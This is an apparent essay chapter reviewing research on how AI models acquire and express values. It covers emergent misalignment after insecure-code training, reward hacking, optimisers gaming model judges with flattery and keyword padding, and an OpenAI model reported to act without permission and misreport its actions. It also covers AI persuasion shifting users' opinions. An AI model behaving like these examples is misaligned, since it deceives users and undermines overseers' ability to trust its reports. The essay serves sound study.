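Teaching a model one bad habit can change the rest of its conduct, which would be unexpected if the model stored each value separately. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes an experiment from the same year in which Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on answers containing computer code with security flaws. The models then behaved badly in conversations that had nothing to do with code. The original study reported that after training on about 6,000 such examples, GPT-4o gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions, which it hadn't done before.

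In the control experiments, training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code when the request made clear that it was for teaching. The code in the teaching examples was just as flawed, but the assistant was helping someone who had asked for it rather than betraying a user by inserting it without warning. The models seem to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would write such an answer, as well as how to write the code.

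There are at least two explanations. Training on betrayal may strengthen a general pattern of bad character that affects other answers, or it may erode the model's earlier safety training, as the full title of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* proposes. Either way, the model's good conduct in different areas depends on something shared.

Documents about good behaviour have provided little protection so far. Tice and colleagues found that their good examples didn't stop misconduct from spreading in this way. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar failure when the misconduct came from *reward hacking*, in which a model cheats on its training tasks to get a high score.

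Good behaviour can spread too. In an OpenAI study, *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) mixed a small amount of training on traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction into ordinary reinforcement learning. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 tests, including tests of deception and cheating, than a model that had received the same amount of training without the work on traits. Many of the tests measure similar things, so the evidence is weaker than it would be from 53 independent tests. If the tests were independent and each model were equally likely to do better on each one, a result this good would happen by luck less than once in a million attempts.

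Training on good behaviour in health conversations alone also reduced deception and cheating elsewhere. The improved model was harder to push into bad behaviour with hostile prompts, and further training on bad medical advice harmed its behaviour on other subjects less. That last experiment compared it with a model that had received no reinforcement learning, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of the protection came from the traits rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

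Together with Baines and colleagues' experiment, these results suggest that models store values at more than one level. A general disposition to be honest or careless seems to carry over widely, perhaps because pretraining text is full of people who behave similarly in different situations. Specific rules, such as how to decide which crew gets the next voyage, carry over poorly unless the model has seen them in use. In the case of the missing friend's diary, good training might therefore reliably produce an assistant that takes both privacy and safety seriously, without determining which it puts first.

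### When a model's judgement becomes the reward

Barnett suggested that developers could hypothetically connect a model's judgements of good and bad to a system that pursues whatever scores highest. Soares objected that values must withstand much stronger pressure than a set of ethical questions applies. Optimisation does put unusual pressure on the model's judgements, because a system that searches for high scores will also find answers the model wrongly scores highly.

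Suppose a model writes advice for people who have read someone else's diary, and a second model, the judge, scores each answer from 0 to 10. For 98% of answers, the score equals the answer's real quality, which is spread evenly between 0 and 9. The other 2% flatter the user and have a real quality of 3, but the judge gives them 10. For each request, the system generates some number of answers and sends the highest-scoring one.

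| Answers generated | Chance of sending flattery | Average score | Average real quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 18% | 8.5 | 7.2 |
| 100 | 87% | 9.9 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 10.0 | 3.0 |

With 10 answers to choose from, the judge improves the advice. With 100, the chance that none of them is flattering is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, and the advice is worse than if the system had sent the first answer it wrote. The score keeps rising as the number of answers grows, so a developer who looked only at the scores would think the system was still improving. Reinforcement learning can have the same effect without generating so many answers at once, because it makes whatever scored well more likely next time, and a trick that begins in 2% of answers can end up in nearly all of them.

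*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found that language models without special training are "easy to exploit with RL" when they judge mathematics. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a model judged a system's explanations while an automatic optimiser rewrote the system's instructions. The judge gave higher scores for certain keywords, so the optimiser made the system begin every explanation with a standard paragraph full of them. This paragraph raised the scores but added no meaning.

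The same study shows how easily developers can overestimate a judge. After the researchers adjusted their judge on 15 test cases, it agreed with human labels on 80% of them, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. If the full set includes the original 15, agreement on the other 39 was about 41%.

Developers can defend against some of this. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tested which known weaknesses a model learns to exploit when it trains against a particular judge, so that developers can screen judges beforehand. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that operate computers through their screens, describes a method that keeps retraining the judge on the system's latest behaviour. According to the survey, developers use model judges for tasks too ambiguous for fixed rules, and keeping those judges reliable as systems continue to train against them is still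 an open problem.

Most of this evidence comes from tasks where someone could eventually check the answer. For example, a mathematician can show that a highly scored proof is wrong. But if a judge model overrates flattering advice about diaries, people can only catch the error by reading the advice, and readers tend to like flattery. The judge may also share the mistakes of the model it is judging, since both learned from similar text.

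Kutasov and colleagues found a mild case of this. Using the preference model from Claude's ordinary training to select examples of good conduct worked even worse than just checking that the assistant had resisted temptation. They think the preference model, much like Claude itself at the time, was poor at judging how to behave in those situations. They also say that their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating, and that developers still need to find a way to make rewards consistent with the constitution.

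## Deployed systems: the values they express and their effect on opinion

Researchers choose the situations in training experiments, but users of a released model bring their own, from break-ups to business plans. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied the values that Anthropic's Claude models express in conversations with users.

The researchers started with a random sample of 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025, mostly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A smaller Claude model removed the conversations that mainly called for facts, which left 308,210. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then described each value in the assistant's replies in one to four words. The researchers defined a value as any consideration about what is good or important that seemed to shape a reply. For example, if a user complained about a mismatched role at work and the assistant suggested reshaping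 it, the label might be "personal agency". Claude recorded users' own values only when they stated them outright, to protect their privacy.

The method produced 3,307 different values for the assistant and 2,483 for the users. "Helpfulness" appeared in 23.4% of the conversations, "professionalism" in 22.9% and "transparency" in 17.4%. The users' most common value, "authenticity", appeared in only 3.8%. Both totals partly reflect the labeller's choice of words, since the ten most common user values include both "clarity" and "clear communication".

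The values the assistant expressed also varied with the task. "Healthy boundaries" was unusually common in relationship advice, "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events, and "human agency" in discussions of the ethics of technology. Anthropic trained these models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but those principles don't specifically include boundaries. The models may have extended the principles to relationships, or learned the idea of boundaries from the many advice columns in their training text.

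Claude also classified how the assistant responded to each user's values.

| Response to the user's values | Share of all 308,210 conversations | Share of those with a value to respond to |
|---|---|---|
| Strong support | 28.2% | 44% |
| Mild support | 14.5% | 23% |
| Neutral acknowledgement | 9.6% | 15% |
| Reframing | 6.6% | 10% |
| Mild resistance | 2.4% | 4% |
| Strong resistance | 3.0% | 5% |

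The assistant used reframing, which means acknowledging a concern and suggesting another way to see it, most often in conversations about mental health and relationships. When it strongly resisted a user, the user usually wanted harmful material, such as hacking techniques. In about a fifth of its supportive replies to users who had expressed a value, it expressed the same value back. Huang and colleagues leave open whether this is good service or flattery.

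### What the labels can miss

The labeller was usually the same Claude model as the assistant, so it may have shared the assistant's blind spots. If the assistant flattered a user, the labeller might have called the reply "encouragement". Human reviewers accepted 98.8% of the labels they checked, but a label can fit a reply and still leave out what was wrong with it. Two parts of the analysis also differ on how often users expressed values. One found stated values in 45% of the conversations, while the other found values to respond to in 64%.

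Rare misconduct is hard to detect with this method. Labels such as "dominance" and "amorality" mostly appeared in about 0.01% of the conversations (around 30), and they helped the researchers find users who might have gotten around the model's training. But the privacy rules remove any label found in only one or a few conversations, so a serious lapse that happened twice would be missing from the results.

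The study also describes only replies and not the motives behind them, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. An assistant that respects privacy and one that only tries to avoid being caught could both advise a user to leave a diary closed, and both could be labeled as showing "respect for privacy".

Anthropic repeated the exercise with newer models in *Claude’s values across models and languages* (July 2026), which covers 309,815 conversations with three models in 20 languages. The researchers grouped the earlier labels into 339 broader values, then looked for values that tended to occur together. This gave them four scales, including one from warmth to rigour and another from deference to caution.

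Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards deference and Opus 4.7 towards caution, with average positions 0.38 standard deviations apart. If positions follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a randomly chosen Sonnet 4.6 conversation about 61% of the time. Replies were also warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian, even after the researchers controlled for task, topic and the users' values. Anthropic notes that two people asking about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, might get different impressions of its quality.

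Anthropic doesn't know why this happens. People may write more warmly in some languages, in which case the model has learned a real difference from text. Post-training may also work less well in languages with less training data, which would make the difference a defect.

The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* notes that a Claude model again did the labelling and that the four scales capture only about 15% of the variation. The results match how Anthropic's staff describe the models, but The Decoder is right that this isn't an independent check.

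Outsiders have had little access to such data. In February 2026 Anthropic began a pilot that lets outside groups, including the evaluation organisation METR, write questions about samples of conversations, though Claude still reads the conversations and answers the questions. Researchers without access can test models on tasks they design. Arunasalam (2025), in *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*, looked for values such as environmentalism and charity in how models carried out everyday tasks. The values the models showed often differed from people's and from one another's.

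### What systems say and what they do

A model that only gives advice acts mostly through its replies. Once it can also send emails or run programs, it can say one thing and do another, like the models that recited the shipping charter and then hired the cheapest crew.

Even within a conversation, the values a model states may differ from those its advice expresses. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) has models say which of ten values they would encourage when advising a particular user, then write the advice, either immediately or after four steps of reasoning. The paper's subtitle, *When Reasoning Fails to Align Values and Actions*, indicates that reasoning first did not eliminate the gap. The "actions" are only written advice, so this is a weaker test than observing what a model does with someone's files.

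In September 2026 OpenAI abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that the model went ahead with tasks without asking permission and wasn't always honest about what it had done. A model this capable could presumably predict that people would object, so it more likely failed to adopt human values than to predict them. This behavior appeared in internal tests, and Mint adds that many of the publicly known security incidents with AI agents involved OpenAI models that were never meant for release. There is less evidence of a gap between predicting values and adopting them in released products.

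### A learner that changes what it learns

Unlike a false claim about bears, a model's false claim about what people value may change what it describes. For example, if a model tells millions of parents that most people object to reading a teenager's diary, some of those parents may come to object too, or at least stop defending the practice. Later models will then train on what those parents write.

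This difficulty applies only to values that exist because people share them, since a model can change what people expect of one another just by describing those expectations. In the town whose residents don't know that they agree about diaries, an accurate model could create the missing rule of manners by reporting their agreement, but an inaccurate one could create a rule that hardly anyone wanted.

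A small bias can grow over repeated rounds of training. Suppose 60% of people oppose reading a teenager's diary, 10 points above an even split. A model exaggerates this lead by half, so 65% of its answers oppose it. In each round, public opinion moves a tenth of the way towards the model's figure, and developers train the next model on the updated opinions. That model again exaggerates the majority's lead by half, up to a maximum of 100% of answers.

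| Round | People opposed | Model's answers opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 65% |
| 1 | 60.5% | 66% |
| 10 | 66% | 74% |
| 20 | 77% | 90% |
| 30 | 90% | 100% |

The first round changes opinion by only half a point, but after 30 rounds the minority has shrunk from 40% to 10% without anyone offering a new argument. If the model reported opinion accurately, opinion would not change. If it always gave the majority's answer, as a model trained to give the "best" reply might, the majority would reach 86% after ten rounds.

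The result depends heavily on what else influences people. Suppose their own experience and conversations with their children also pull opinion a tenth of the way back towards 60% in each round. Opinion then settles at 70% opposed, where the two forces balance. No calculation can show which version is closer to the truth, because nobody knows how strong either force is.

The views expressed in the training text can drift from people's actual views even if nobody changes their mind. If people wrote four-fifths of the new text about diaries and the model wrote the rest, 61% of that text would express opposition when only 60% of people were opposed. A survey could expose this error. But if the model has changed people's minds, the results of a new survey will match its output, and it will look accurate partly because it influenced the answers.

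### How far AI systems move opinion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a single conversation can shift someone's opinion. In most of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours preparing. The AI systems still moved people's ratings 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did.

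The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information in its replies. These averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI system to replies of human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI.

Changing people's values can be legitimate, as when Frederick Douglass argued against slavery, provided they change their minds for good reasons. The results raise doubts about whether they do. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were accurate.

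Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted the participants again five to ten months later. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In a separate experiment, AI conversations raised far more money for charity than canvassers did, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

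The conversations had a median length of 14 minutes, and a lasting effect of 1.9 points from one of them could still matter for people who talk to a chatbot every day. But nobody has shown that such effects accumulate. The AI systems in these experiments were also trying to persuade, which an ordinary assistant usually isn't.

Writing assistants can influence people without arguing with them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant set up to favour one side, and this affected both the opinions in their posts and their answers to a later survey.

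*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in March 2026, reports a similar result from two later experiments with 2,582 people. Participants wrote about social issues while an assistant suggested biased ways to complete their sentences, and their attitudes moved towards the assistant's position. Neither warning them about the bias beforehand nor telling them about it afterwards reduced the shift.

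*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, 2026) suggests how writing with AI can influence people's opinions. Interviews with 19 writers and an analysis of 1,291 writing sessions showed that people spent much of their effort judging the AI's suggestions, which left less for forming ideas of their own. They felt in full control because they could always edit the text, and they didn't notice the AI's influence.

These studies measured opinions on particular issues. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) instead gave 200 people a questionnaire about their general priorities before and after conversations about dilemmas. According to its full title, talking with language models temporarily shifted those priorities towards a more personal focus. The study was small, with 50 people in each of four conditions.

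### Whether writing is becoming more uniform

AI assistance can also change people's writing more than their opinions. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political proposals. An AI model then produced a version from each writer's rating, notes or full paragraph, and the writers could edit this version until it reflected their opinion. They edited it only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases.

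About 10,000 other people read the paragraphs without knowing which ones involved AI, and rated the writers on 29 characteristics. The AI-assisted writers seemed more alike on 22 of these. For example, the standard deviation of their apparent confidence fell from 24.1 to 20.5 points, mostly because unconfident writers sounded much surer of themselves. The assisted writers also seemed more hopeful and less angry.

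But AI assistance made the writers' political opinions seem 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, and most writers said they didn't want that. So the pull isn't simply towards the majority, as it was in the diary calculation. A model trained on such text might instead overestimate how sure people on both sides are of their views.

AI systems that differ from one another might push people in different directions, which would weaken the loop. Arunasalam's results give some reason to hope so, but in Röttger and colleagues' study, Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek nearly always distorted the writing in the same direction.

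### How much of the loop researchers have measured

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, have come closest to observing the whole loop, in which a system learns a bias from people and passes it back to them. They briefly showed 50 people groups of 12 faces and asked whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the groups were more sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers labelled 65% of the groups "sad". The researchers then showed the classifier's answers to new participants, who had initially answered "sad" 50% of the time. These participants went on to answer "sad" 56% of the time, rising to 61% by the end, even though they answered for each group before seeing the classifier's answer.

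When people learned from other people's answers instead, the bias didn't grow. The classifier made it worse because the answers it learned from were inconsistent. In an extreme version, the classifier was trained on randomly assigned answers, 53% of them "sad", and it learned to say "sad" every time. Since the faces gave no clue to the answer, the classifier could do no better than always picking the more common one.

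Questions that divide people resemble this extreme case when a language model has to give a single reply, or when post-training has taught it to favour one. But the face task had a correct answer, and people may give up a perceptual guess more easily than a moral conviction. Glickman and Sharot also measured only one pass through the loop. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* found that AI can also counter a bias. AI-written descriptions that reinforced gender stereotypes made people's choices more stereotyped, while descriptions that challenged the stereotypes reversed the pattern.

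Researchers have separately measured several links in the feedback loop between AI systems and human values. AI systems can change what people write and, for a while, what they think, and systems trained on biased answers can exaggerate the bias. The long-term loop is still a conjecture, because nobody has followed a population through several generations of models to see whether its values drift towards those the models express.

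Measuring how AI systems affect opinion would require an estimate of what people would have thought without them. Surveys of people who rarely use chatbots would help, although those people differ in other ways and also read text that AI systems wrote. Developers could preserve text written before chatbots as a record of opinion that AI had not influenced, but opinions also change for good reasons. Anyone who used a record ending in 1958 as the standard would have counted Americans' later acceptance of marriage between Black and white people as an error.
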